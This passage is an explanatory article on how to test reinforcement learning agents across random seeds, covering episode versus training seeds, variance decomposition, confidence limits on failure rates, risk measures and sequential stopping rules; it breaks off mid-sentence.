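# Testing reinforcement learning agents across many random seeds

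## What an episode seed sets and how agents are tested with many of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what the program currently observes. Most writers use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably once training is over. Researchers have trained such agents to play Go and StarCraft, control walking robots and drive simulated cars.

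Before relying on an agent, people need to know how often it fails. The usual method is to run it on the task many times and average the results. A random number generator picks the starting situation for each run, and a whole number called the seed starts the generator, so people talk of testing an agent "on a hundred seeds". What we can conclude from a hundred seeds without a failure depends on what a seed controls, which a very small task can illustrate.

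### The CartPole task

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and at every time step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole from falling. The current version of the task comes from the open-source library presented in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reset function, which begins each attempt, draws all four values uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. Angles are in radians, so the pole starts within about 3° of upright, on a cart close to the centre and barely moving.

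An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, which depends on the state the environment has reached, such as a fallen pole, from truncation, which means only that time ran out. This suggests an obvious failure check (the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure), which is to count terminated CartPole episodes as failures and truncated ones as successes.

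Most researchers also report the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 500, and Gymnasium sets the task's reward threshold at 475. An agent's average return can be above this threshold even if the agent fails in 5% of episodes. For example, if 5 episodes in 100 end with the pole down after 20 steps and the other 95 run to the 500-step limit, the average return is 476.

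### A seed is an index

A tester can pass a seed to the reset function. According to Gymnasium's *Env*, an integer seed initialises the environment's own random number generator. The generator is a fixed procedure that turns a starting value into a long stream of numbers that look statistically random, and the same starting value always yields the same stream. CartPole scales the first four numbers in the stream to its range and uses no randomness after that.

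Gymnasium's CartPole page gives the four starting offsets for seed 123 with the range widened to ±0.1: 0.036, −0.089, −0.056 and −0.063. At the normal range, the same seed gives half of each number (0.018, −0.045, −0.028 and −0.032), because the random stream is the same and only the scaling has changed. A seed is an index into a generator, and the environment's code determines what the resulting numbers mean, so the seed alone does not specify a starting situation. In POGEMA, a grid world where agents find their way to targets, each seed gives a completely different map with new starting points and targets, and reusing a seed gives the same map again.

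Episodes with adjacent seeds are no more alike than episodes with distant seeds. Gymnasium's *Utility functions* confirms that Gymnasium uses random number generators from NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, and NumPy scrambles every seed before using it. NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* explains that if a program copied the seed directly into the starting state of a common type of generator, adjacent seeds such as 12345 and 12346 would produce very similar streams of numbers. NumPy therefore passes the seed through a hash, a function in which flipping any one input bit has about an even chance of flipping each output bit, so close seeds lead to starting states that are far apart. Seeds 1 to 100 are 100 separate draws from one distribution, just as seeds 501 to 600 would be, and if the agent drops the pole on seed 57, the tester learns nothing about seeds 56 and 58.

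Careless seeding can make tests repeat starting positions. The reset function restarts the generator whenever it receives an integer, so a script that passes seed 42 at every reset runs a hundred episodes from the same starting position. Gymnasium recommends seeding once and then calling reset without a seed, which continues the random stream. Using a new seed for each episode also works, and lets the tester replay any single failure later. If one test uses seeds 1 to 100 and a repeat uses seeds 2 to 101, the two share 99 starting positions. According to NumPy's *Bit generators*, small seeds, including 0, are fine in themselves, but anyone who wants to draw inferences or publish should choose seeds from a larger set, because a small set puts some of the generator's starting states out of reach.

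### Notation

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use a notation that keeps the pieces apart. A scenario $x$ is the starting situation and settings of an episode. Scenarios come from a distribution $P_X$, the test distribution. In CartPole $x$ is a list of four numbers and $P_X$ is uniform over a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 0.1; in the two tasks that Uesato and colleagues studied, $x$ is the shape of a race track or the joint positions of a standing humanoid. A second variable, $Z$, with distribution $P_Z$, collects all the remaining chance in the agent and the environment. The failure check becomes a function $c(x, Z)$, equal to 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not, and the failure probability is its mean:

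$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)], \qquad X \sim P_X,\ Z \sim P_Z.$$

Random testing, or vanilla Monte Carlo, draws $N$ scenarios from $P_X$, runs the agent once on each, and estimates $p$ as the fraction of runs that fail.

In CartPole, if the agent always acts the same way on the same observation, $Z$ has no effect, and the starting point in the cube alone determines whether the agent falls. The failure probability $p$ is then the share of the cube's volume from which the agent falls, and each seed acts as a uniform random draw from the cube. If the agent's actions are partly random, the same starting point can lead to success on one run and failure on the next.

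Uesato and colleagues treat $Z$ as something the tester neither observes nor controls. In a simulator, the tester often has some control, because the episode seed also fixes the chance events the environment generates later, while the agent's random choices usually come from a separate generator. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a study of robot policies in simulated kitchens, held 30 scenes fixed in each of 24 tasks and ran every scene under 16 different seeds for the policy's noise, for a total of 11,520 runs, so only $Z$ varied within a scene. Control is rarely complete. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) knew of no way to fix which direction other vehicles take at intersections in the driving simulator CARLA. A physical robot has no seed to set, and when *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) ran the same policy twice on a low-cost arm with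 the same ten placements, the scores differed.

### The test loop

The standard procedure, described by Bista (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning*, begins by freezing the policy so that its parameters no longer change. Training scores are a poor substitute for testing the frozen policy, because the policy was still changing when it earned them and, in most algorithms, also took random actions to explore. In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stopped once 16 of the latest 20 episodes had succeeded. The experimenters then froze three agents per task and ran each for 20 episodes on seeds that training had not used. The CartPole agents succeeded in 29 of 60 episodes (48%), compared with at least 80% of their last 20 training episodes. Part of the drop is probably due to selection, because a rule that stops training after a run of successes will sometimes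 stop it when the agent was just lucky.

Next the tester decides how the agent picks its actions. Many policies output a probability for each action, and the agent can either sample from those probabilities or act greedily, always taking the most probable action. These are in effect two agents with two values of $p$. The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, acts greedily by default (*Evaluation Helper*), and the library's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* notes that this often gives better scores. A safety test should use whichever setting the agent will have when deployed.

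The agent is then run for $N$ episodes. Stable-Baselines3 runs 10 by default and recommends 5 to 20 for periodic checks on the average return. That range is reasonable for following the progress of training but seems very small for studying rare failures. If several copies of the environment run in parallel, each needs a fixed quota of episodes, because taking the first $N$ to finish would favour short episodes, which in CartPole are the failures.

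For each episode, the tester logs the seed, the return, the length, how the episode ended, and the result of the failure check. According to Stable-Baselines3, layers of code around an environment may rescale rewards or cut episodes short, and the log then records the altered values unless a monitor sits underneath those layers.

The last step is to report the result, normally as a mean with an interval that shows how much it could have varied by chance. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) instead scores a policy by its lowest result over $N$ seeds, each of which fixes the walls and starting positions of a game level. This prevents one lucky level from inflating the score and lets a search abandon a bad candidate after a couple of runs. However, minimums are hard to compare across tests of different sizes, because a minimum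 can fall but never rise as $N$ grows. The minimum also does not estimate $p$.

### Drawing scenarios and choosing them

Testing across random seeds is normally simulation-based, because the episodes run in a simulator. It differs from the alternatives mainly in how it chooses the scenario $x$. Random testing samples $x$ from $P_X$, whereas the alternatives choose scenarios that look likely to cause problems.

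Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same driving and body-physics simulators. Vanilla Monte Carlo drew tracks and postures from $P_X$, while an adversary picked those on which it predicted a failure. Mazouni and Gotlieb use software-testing terms to describe a test case as setting the environment to an initial state, letting the agent run, and checking the final state for failure with a "test oracle". That description fits both approaches. Their study compared initial states drawn at random with ones made by altering earlier states. *DreamTest* (2026) looks for configurations that a trained agent still fails on, using the record of the agent's training episodes to predict where they are.

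CartPole also lets a tester choose the starting position. The reset function accepts new bounds, and setting them to 0.04 and 0.05 makes every episode start with the cart off-centre and moving outward and the pole already tipping the same way. A search for failures has to vary $x$ rather than the seed. Starting positions that are close together tend to produce similar episodes, so a tester who finds one near-miss can look for others nearby. The hash removes any such pattern from the seeds.

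Many tests combine hand-picked conditions with random seeds. To test a controller of network traffic and drones, Bista picks stress conditions by hand, such as 1.5 times the normal traffic or measurements that arrive 200 milliseconds late, and runs several seeds under each. Ten failures in ten hand-picked scenarios show that the agent can fail, but estimating $p$ from them requires correcting for how rarely those scenarios occur.

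### From no failures to "safe enough"

Suppose an agent has come through $N$ episodes on $N$ different seeds without a single failure. A tester who wants to conclude from this record that people can use the agent needs four premises besides:

1. The episodes are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The agent will meet that distribution in use.
3. The failure check catches every failure that matters.
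4. $N$ is large enough for the failure rate that users can tolerate.

Therefore the agent is safe enough to use.

Using many seeds doesn't guarantee any of the four. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), another study of simulated robots, tested policies only on scene seeds where an expert had first succeeded, and replaced a few seeds that made the rendering software fail. Screening makes sense for comparing policies, since every policy may fail in a scene where the expert fails. But the screened scenes are no longer an unfiltered sample from the simulator's generator, and a robot at work will meet scenes that nobody has screened.

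The failure check can also miss a failure that is about to happen, even in CartPole. An agent passes even if its pole is leaning at 11° and tipping outward at step 500. Towers and colleagues describe the same effect in a racing task. If the episode terminates at the finish line, an agent that is about to crash just beyond it is not penalized.

How large $N$ must be depends on what failure rate is acceptable, which the test cannot determine. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would lose by deploying any car whose chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 100 million per mile. For a CartPole demonstration, one dropped pole in twenty may be acceptable. Running more episodes helps with this fourth premise but not with the second or third. Even a million episodes that start within 3° of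 upright don't show what the agent does when somebody bumps the cart.

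## Training seeds, test scenarios and repeat runs measure different things

Testing on a hundred episode seeds evaluates a single agent. Training has its own seed, which typically fixes the initial weights of the agent's neural network and the random actions the agent tries while learning. Training again with another seed produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. When researchers write that they "used many seeds", they may mean many episodes or many training runs, which support different claims.

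To support a claim that one particular agent is good, the tester keeps that agent fixed and runs many episodes. An argument that an agent is "safe enough" because it had "no failures in $N$ episodes" needs this kind of test, because people will use that particular agent.

Someone who invents a new training algorithm wants to claim that it will probably produce a good agent the next time it is used. Supporting that claim takes many training runs, each of which yields one agent. The claim also matters for safety if a developer tests an agent and then retrains it before release, because the released agent is not the one that passed the tests.

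Showing that a result holds in new scenarios requires testing on many scenarios. CartPole tests do this automatically because every episode seed gives a new starting position, but many other tests use a fixed list of maps or tasks. Running an agent a thousand times on the same 64 maps gives a very precise score for those maps but little evidence of how it would do on others.

### One agent is one sample of a training method

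Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the training runs failed. Someone who trains just once on this task has a 70% chance of getting a working agent, which might then succeed in all 100 test episodes. Those episodes test one agent from one training run, so anyone who counts them as 100 observations of PPO will wrongly conclude that it hardly ever fails.

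Careful experimenters therefore reduce each agent to one number before comparing methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) averaged 100 episodes after training into a single score per run. Another option is to keep the individual episodes but account for which agent produced them. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. Each resample draws training seeds first and then test items within each seed, because all the items of one seed share a trained agent. With only three training seeds this is still crude, because one resample in nine contains the same agent three times.

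*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trained CartPole agents on eight seeds and tested each policy on 100 held-out episodes. The paper states that its intervals cover variation across episodes but not across training seeds. The intervals describe those eight agents well enough, but the result of a ninth training run could easily fall outside them.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

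*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much each source of randomness contributes in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a 7×7 grid and sees only the 5×5 patch in front of it. A map seed fixes the walls and the positions of the agent, the ball and a green key that serves as a distractor.

The study compares two neural network architectures. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) chooses each action from the current view alone, while an LSTM (long short-term memory network) also uses an internal state that carries information from earlier steps. Reveron-Fonseca trained each architecture on the same 30 training seeds and ran all 60 agents on the same 64 test maps, none of which appeared in training. Every saved agent then played each map three more times, with new random numbers for choosing actions.

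Let $y_{smr}$ be 1 if the agent from training seed $s$ gets the ball on map $m$ in replay $r$, and 0 if not. Following generalizability theory, a branch of statistics long used for test scores and ratings, Reveron-Fonseca writes the outcome as a sum:

$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}$$

- $\mu$ is the average success rate over all training seeds and maps.
- $a_s$ is how much better or worse the agent from seed $s$ is than the average agent.
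- $b_m$ is how much easier or harder map $m$ is for all agents.
- $(ab)_{sm}$ is how much better or worse this agent does on this map than $a_s$ and $b_m$ together predict.
- $e_{smr}$ is evaluation noise: the same agent on the same map succeeds in one replay and fails in the next.

In the notation of the previous section, a map is a scenario $x$ and the noise comes from $Z$. We need the replays to separate the last two terms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) crossed five reward functions with five training seeds but ran each combination only once, so the interaction between reward function and seed can't be separated from the noise.

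Each of the four effects has a variance. For an average over $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ plays per map, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed×map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

Training more agents shrinks every term except the map term. Testing on more maps shrinks every term except the seed term. Extra replays shrink only the noise term.

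The claim being tested determines which terms belong in the sum. For a claim about one agent, $a_s$ is part of what the tester wants to measure, so the seed term drops out. For a comparison of two architectures on the same 64 maps, the map term drops out, because in this model a hard map lowers both scores equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents and doesn't count effects that shift all models equally as error when comparing them. A claim about how well a training method does on new maps needs all four terms.

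### A worked case

For the MLP, Reveron-Fonseca estimated variances of 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for their interaction and 0.1313 for noise. These add up to 0.2440, close to the variance of a yes/no outcome with a 59% success rate.

Suppose someone trains one MLP agent and runs it once on each of 100 new maps. All 100 runs share one training seed, so the seed variance of 0.0032 is not divided by 100. The variance of the average result is therefore 0.0032 + 0.2408/100 = 0.0056, which gives a 95% interval of ±14.7 percentage points. Treating the runs as 100 independent samples of the training method gives a variance of 0.2440/100 = 0.00244 and an interval of only ±9.7 points, which would be right if a separately trained agent had played each map. The error gets worse with more maps. With 10,000, the incorrect interval shrinks to ±1 point, while the correct one is still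 ±11.

The next table applies the formula to other designs. It gives the half-width of the 95% interval for the MLP's average success rate, in percentage points.

| Training seeds | Maps | Plays per map | Claim about the same maps | Claim about new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | ±14.6 | ±16.4 |
| 1 | 64 | 100 | ±11.6 | ±13.8 |
| 30 | 64 | 1 | ±2.7 | ±7.9 |
| 300 | 64 | 1 | ±0.8 | ±7.4 |
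| 30 | 640 | 1 | ±2.1 | ±3.1 |

Increasing the number of training seeds from 30 to 300 barely narrows the interval for new maps, whereas using ten times as many maps narrows it by more than half. Even with unlimited training seeds, an interval of ±5 points for new maps would require 140 maps.

### One seed for everything

A script can use the same seed for both training and testing. The agent in run 1 then trains with seed 1 and plays test maps generated from seed 1, and the agent in run 2 does the same with seed 2. If run 1 scores 66% and run 2 scores 50%, nobody can tell whether the second agent is worse or its maps were harder. Given the variances above, the difference between the scores of two equally good MLP agents, each tested on its own 64 maps, has a standard deviation of about 9 points.

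The average over many such runs is still a fair estimate, and it covers more maps than a shared list would. But a researcher who picks the best run is partly picking the easiest maps. If the random streams for training and testing start from the same seed, the test may also repeat scenarios from training.

The remedy is to number training seeds and evaluation seeds separately. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) gives each score one index for the training seed and another for the evaluation seed. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a language-model agent with three training seeds and tested every final version on the same evaluation seeds, so its reported spread reflects differences between training runs.

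### What the XLand-MiniGrid study found

The LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP agents in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM agents did better on 29 of the 30 training seeds and tied on the other.

With one play per map, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance in scores between LSTM agents and 37% between MLP agents. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between the agents. More replays can't remove those differences, so a precise average requires more training runs.

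The opposite was true of a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. Reveron-Fonseca checked each agent on 32 validation maps after every 10,000 training steps and counted the task as acquired when two checks in a row reached 75%. Of the 30 LSTM agents, 26 acquired it, and none of the MLP agents did. But 76% of the variance in the LSTM verdicts was evaluation noise, and replaying the saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30. Just two extra failures can change a verdict, because they take an agent from 25 maps out of 32 (78%) to 23 (72%), below the 75% threshold.

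Reveron-Fonseca also calculated how many paired training seeds, meaning seeds on which both architectures train, a standard significance test would need to detect a true gap four times in five. Detecting a 20-point gap in final success takes 3 seeds, a 10-point gap 11 and a 5-point gap 43. Playing each map three times instead of once reduces the 43 seeds only to 36. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task takes 93 seeds, or 46 with three plays per map.

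All these numbers are for the fixed list of 64 maps. Measuring the average gap to within ±5 points takes 21 training seeds on that list, but 178 for a claim about new maps, because the number of maps then limits the precision.

The gap was real, but memory explained little of it. In a second set of runs, with longer training and 64 new maps, the LSTM reached 95.0% and the MLP 61.9%. When the MLP also received the current time step as an input, it reached 90.7%. Knowing the time is useful because episodes end after 32 steps and the reward for success falls with every step, and an LSTM can count the steps. Reveron-Fonseca had to change the agents to explain the gap, since more seeds would only have measured it more precisely.

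The study covers one task, one learning algorithm and networks with fewer than 12,000 parameters, so the variance shares could be very different elsewhere. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which trained agents to click on a screen, found no evaluation noise because its saved agents behaved identically on every replay. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance there, and most of the rest came from the batch of training data each agent received and from unexplained differences between runs. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), however, found average variances between training seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments, not far below the 0.0055 that the formula gives for scores of single MLP agents. A short pilot with replays is probably a better guide to a new task than any of these figures.

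### How many training seeds researchers run

Reporting several training seeds became a serious concern after Henderson, Islam and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$) and could have been mistaken for the results of two different algorithms. Some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only their best ones.

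Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two identical algorithms, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", on five training seeds each and found a significant difference ($p = 0.031$). They advised running at least 20 seeds in a pilot, because the spread among five is too unreliable for planning a larger experiment.

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) calculated that increasing the number of test episodes from ten to 100 per agent, in the common design with ten training seeds, would bring only minor gains. In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that a reliable median score required roughly 50 to 100 runs, rather than the usual 3 to 10. *Position* (2024) estimated that reliably identifying the best algorithm requires hundreds to thousands of seeds for each task.

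Papers from 2025 and 2026 use very different numbers of training seeds, and the compute needed for training seems to explain much of the difference. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) used 350 training seeds per condition on tasks small enough to calculate each agent's performance exactly, so its intervals contain no evaluation noise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports ten seeds. In its trials, the 95% interval around the average score was about ±90% of that score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five.

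Three training seeds remain common for language models, as in *MLToolBench* and *How Much, Then Where*, but that is only enough to detect large effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs of a language model and calculated that detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99.

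Many papers now follow Agarwal and colleagues in reporting the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first used three training seeds, added six more to rule out luck, and then averaged the middle five of the nine scores. The interquartile mean makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it summarizes failures poorly. If 30 runs in 100 fail, as PPO's did on the pendulum task, it excludes 25 of those 30.

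*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a more useful measure for that purpose, a 95% interval for the probability that a new training run will produce an agent that succeeds in most of its episodes. When all 50 training runs produce such an agent, the interval extends from 92.9% to 100%. That result is consistent with a method that fails to produce one in about 1 of every 14 runs.

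## What a given number of episodes says about average return and failure rate

Testing across episode seeds is most useful once a developer has chosen one trained agent and frozen it. If the episodes are independent draws from the test distribution, the tester can use short formulas to calculate limits on the failure probability $p$ from the results. These limits hold for any policy, so the tester doesn't need to know about the neural network's internals, its training or the simulator's physics.

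*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) treats a simulator as a random number generator. However complicated the robot and its surroundings are, each episode yields one number, such as a total cost, or 1 for failure and 0 for success. The paper's limits depend only on the number of episodes and how often the tester is willing to be wrong, not on the number of variables in a scenario. Testing every combination of ten values for each of CartPole's four starting variables takes 10,000 episodes, and with 20 variables it would take $10^{20}$. A thousand random episodes support the same limit on $p$ in both cases.

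### No failures in N episodes

An agent that fails with probability $p$ gets through one episode with probability $1-p$, and through $N$ independent episodes with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The tester decides how much luck to allow for, usually 5%, and solves

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}.$$

Any agent with a failure probability above $p_U$ had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p_U \approx 3/N$.

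The 95% confidence means that a tester who always uses this procedure will state a limit that is too low in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

Multiplying the limit by a million gives the highest expected number of failures in a million uses that is consistent with the test results. This assumes that episodes in use follow the same distribution as those in the test.

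| Episodes without a failure | 95% limit on $p$ | Expected failures in a million uses, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

An agent that completes 100 episodes without failing could still fail almost 30,000 times in a million uses. Uesato and colleagues say that showing a failure rate below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes, and 95% confidence requires three times as many. Their hypothetical car company, which can tolerate one crash per 100 million miles, would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

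Koopman and Wagner (2016) did the same calculation with real crash figures in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 401.4 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, which would take a test fleet as large as the city's about five months.

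The car must also be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car exactly as safe as the taxi drivers would drive 401.4 million miles without a critical crash only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would have to crash about 28 times less often than they do. Short tests have the opposite problem, because nearly every agent passes them. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes, would pass a test of 1,000 episodes 99% of the time.

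### When some episodes fail

If the agent fails $k$ times in $N$ episodes, the tester looks for the failure probability at which so few failures would be a 5% event. The limit is the value of $q$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

When $k = 0$, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes the one above. This method gives the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval. One failure in 100 episodes raises the limit from 2.95% to 4.66%, and three failures raise it to 7.57%. In 1,000 episodes, the limits for zero, one and three failures are 0.30%, 0.47% and 0.77%.

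A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For one failure in 100 episodes, it runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. For no failures in 100 episodes, its upper limit is 3.6%, compared with 2.95% for a one-sided interval, so a report should state which kind it uses.

The usual interval of the mean plus or minus two standard errors does not work when no failures are observed. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point $p = 0$. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that a zero standard error does not establish that the true failure probability is zero.

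One way to use a limit on $p$ is to accept an agent only if the limit is below the failure rate that users can tolerate. Vincent and colleagues tried this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that fails if its torso leaves a set range of heights. They tolerated a failure rate of 30% and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a policy, and ran ten episodes per test, so a policy passed if it failed at most once. They generated 20 policies from random actions and repeated the test 1,000 times on each. Policies with a true failure rate above 30% passed in fewer than 20% of the repeats, as the theory guarantees. The guarantee covers only wrong acceptances, and a good policy can still be rejected. By the binomial formula, a policy that fails 10% of the time would be rejected by this test about once in four attempts.

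### The average return

For returns, the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It needs independent episodes and a range $[a, b]$ that the return can never leave. If $\bar G$ is the average return over $N$ episodes and $\mu$ the true mean, then

$$P\big(|\bar G - \mu| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2Nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

CartPole returns lie between 0 and 500. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives an interval of ±68 for 100 episodes and ±6.8 for 10,000. The interval is wide because the inequality uses only the range of the returns. Its width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so making it ten times narrower requires 100 times as many episodes.

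Average return is a poor way to detect rare failures. If one CartPole agent never drops the pole and another drops it after 20 steps in one of every 1,000 episodes, their mean returns are 500 and 499.52. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a mean to within ±0.48 with 95% confidence takes about two million episodes, whereas 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

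Giving the catastrophe a huge negative reward makes the mean reflect what matters, but it also widens the range of rewards. Suppose the car company scores each faultless mile as 1 and each crash as −100 million. Until the first crash, the average is exactly 1 per mile, however dangerous the car is. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a crash that hasn't happened yet, because the range includes it, but it requires about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ miles to estimate the average to within ±1, whereas counting crashes takes 300 million. A tester who cares about a particular failure should therefore count it separately, whatever the reward function is.

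### The worst episodes

Between the average and a yes/no failure check lie two measures that finance uses for bad days on the market. Both apply to a cost $J$, where higher is worse. The value at risk at level $\tau$ is the smallest cost that a share $\tau$ of episodes stays at or below. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst $1-\tau$ share:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau = \inf\{y : P(J \le y) \ge \tau\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma \, d\gamma.$$

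Suppose a CartPole agent drops the pole after 20 steps in 5% of episodes and reaches the maximum of 500 steps in the rest. If an episode's loss is the number of steps by which it falls short of 500, the agent's mean loss is 24. Its value at risk at the 90% level is 0, because at least 90% of episodes have no loss. Its conditional value at risk at that level is 240, because half of the worst tenth of episodes have a loss of 480 and the other half have none. Conditional value at risk at level $\tau$ always includes severe failures rarer than $1-\tau$, which value at risk can miss entirely.

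Vincent and colleagues give limits for both measures that hold for a finite number of episodes and any distribution of costs. For value at risk, the tester sorts the $n$ costs from lowest to highest and uses the $k$-th as the limit. The index $k$ is the smallest for which a binomial variable with $n$ trials and success probability $\tau$ has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of being below $k$, where $\delta$ is the accepted error rate. With $\tau = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this requires at least 299 episodes, and at 299 the limit is the highest cost in the sample. The minimum follows from the zero-failure equation, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05.

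To compute the upper limit on the mean cost, the tester replaces the lowest share $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the sampled costs with the worst possible cost, then averages the whole sample. For conditional value at risk, the tester makes the same replacement but averages only the worst $1-\tau$ share. At the 99% level and 95% confidence, the tester needs 14,979 episodes to get a limit below the worst possible cost. Both limits require the tester to know that worst cost in advance. Otherwise, an event too rare to appear in the sample could have a cost high enough to push the true mean above any limit.

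In one of their experiments, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah started from slightly varied positions. They computed the limit on the 70% value at risk from 100 episodes, with a 20% error rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The limit here is the 75th lowest of the 100 costs. It was at or above the true value in at least 80% of the repeats, and fairly close to it. In similar experiments with other simulated robots, the limits on the mean and the conditional value at risk also held but were rather loose at 100 episodes.

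### Stopping when the result looks good

All these limits assume that the tester froze the agent and chose $N$ before seeing any results. Suppose a tester wants to show that $p$ is below 5%, which takes 59 episodes without a failure. The agent fails once, so the tester extends the run to 93 episodes, where one failure is allowed. After a second failure the tester extends it to 124 episodes, and after a third to 153. Each number is correct for a test planned at that size. But an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time now has four chances to pass, and passes 10.6% of the time instead of 5%.

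People comparing two robot policies often add trials because the first batch was inconclusive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, call this p-hacking, even when the tester means no harm. In simulated comparisons, they repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, as results came in. This produced false positives more often than the test's 5% error rate allows.

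The simple remedy is to choose $N$ in advance and stick to it. A tester who wants a fixed number of interim looks can also divide the 5% among them, so four looks get 1.25% each. Sequential tests allow a look after every episode. In STEP, the sequential test that Snyder and colleagues propose, the tester sets a maximum number of trials and gives each one an equal share of the permitted error. Before the first trial, a computer works out which combinations of successes are lopsided enough to stop the test.

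On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP and two older sequential tests would have reached a decision after 17 to 23 trials per policy. The trials used five starting arrangements, ten times each, so the result is stronger evidence about those five than about towel folding in general. On a task with a toy carrot, the success rates were closer, at 59% and 68%. None of the three tests had reached a decision after 100 trials, and Snyder and colleagues calculated that a confident answer would take around 500.

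STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which also works with returns and partial credit, as long as each score lies between 0 and 1. It tracks a quantity $X$ that behaves like a gambler's capital. $X$ starts at 1, and after each pair of trials

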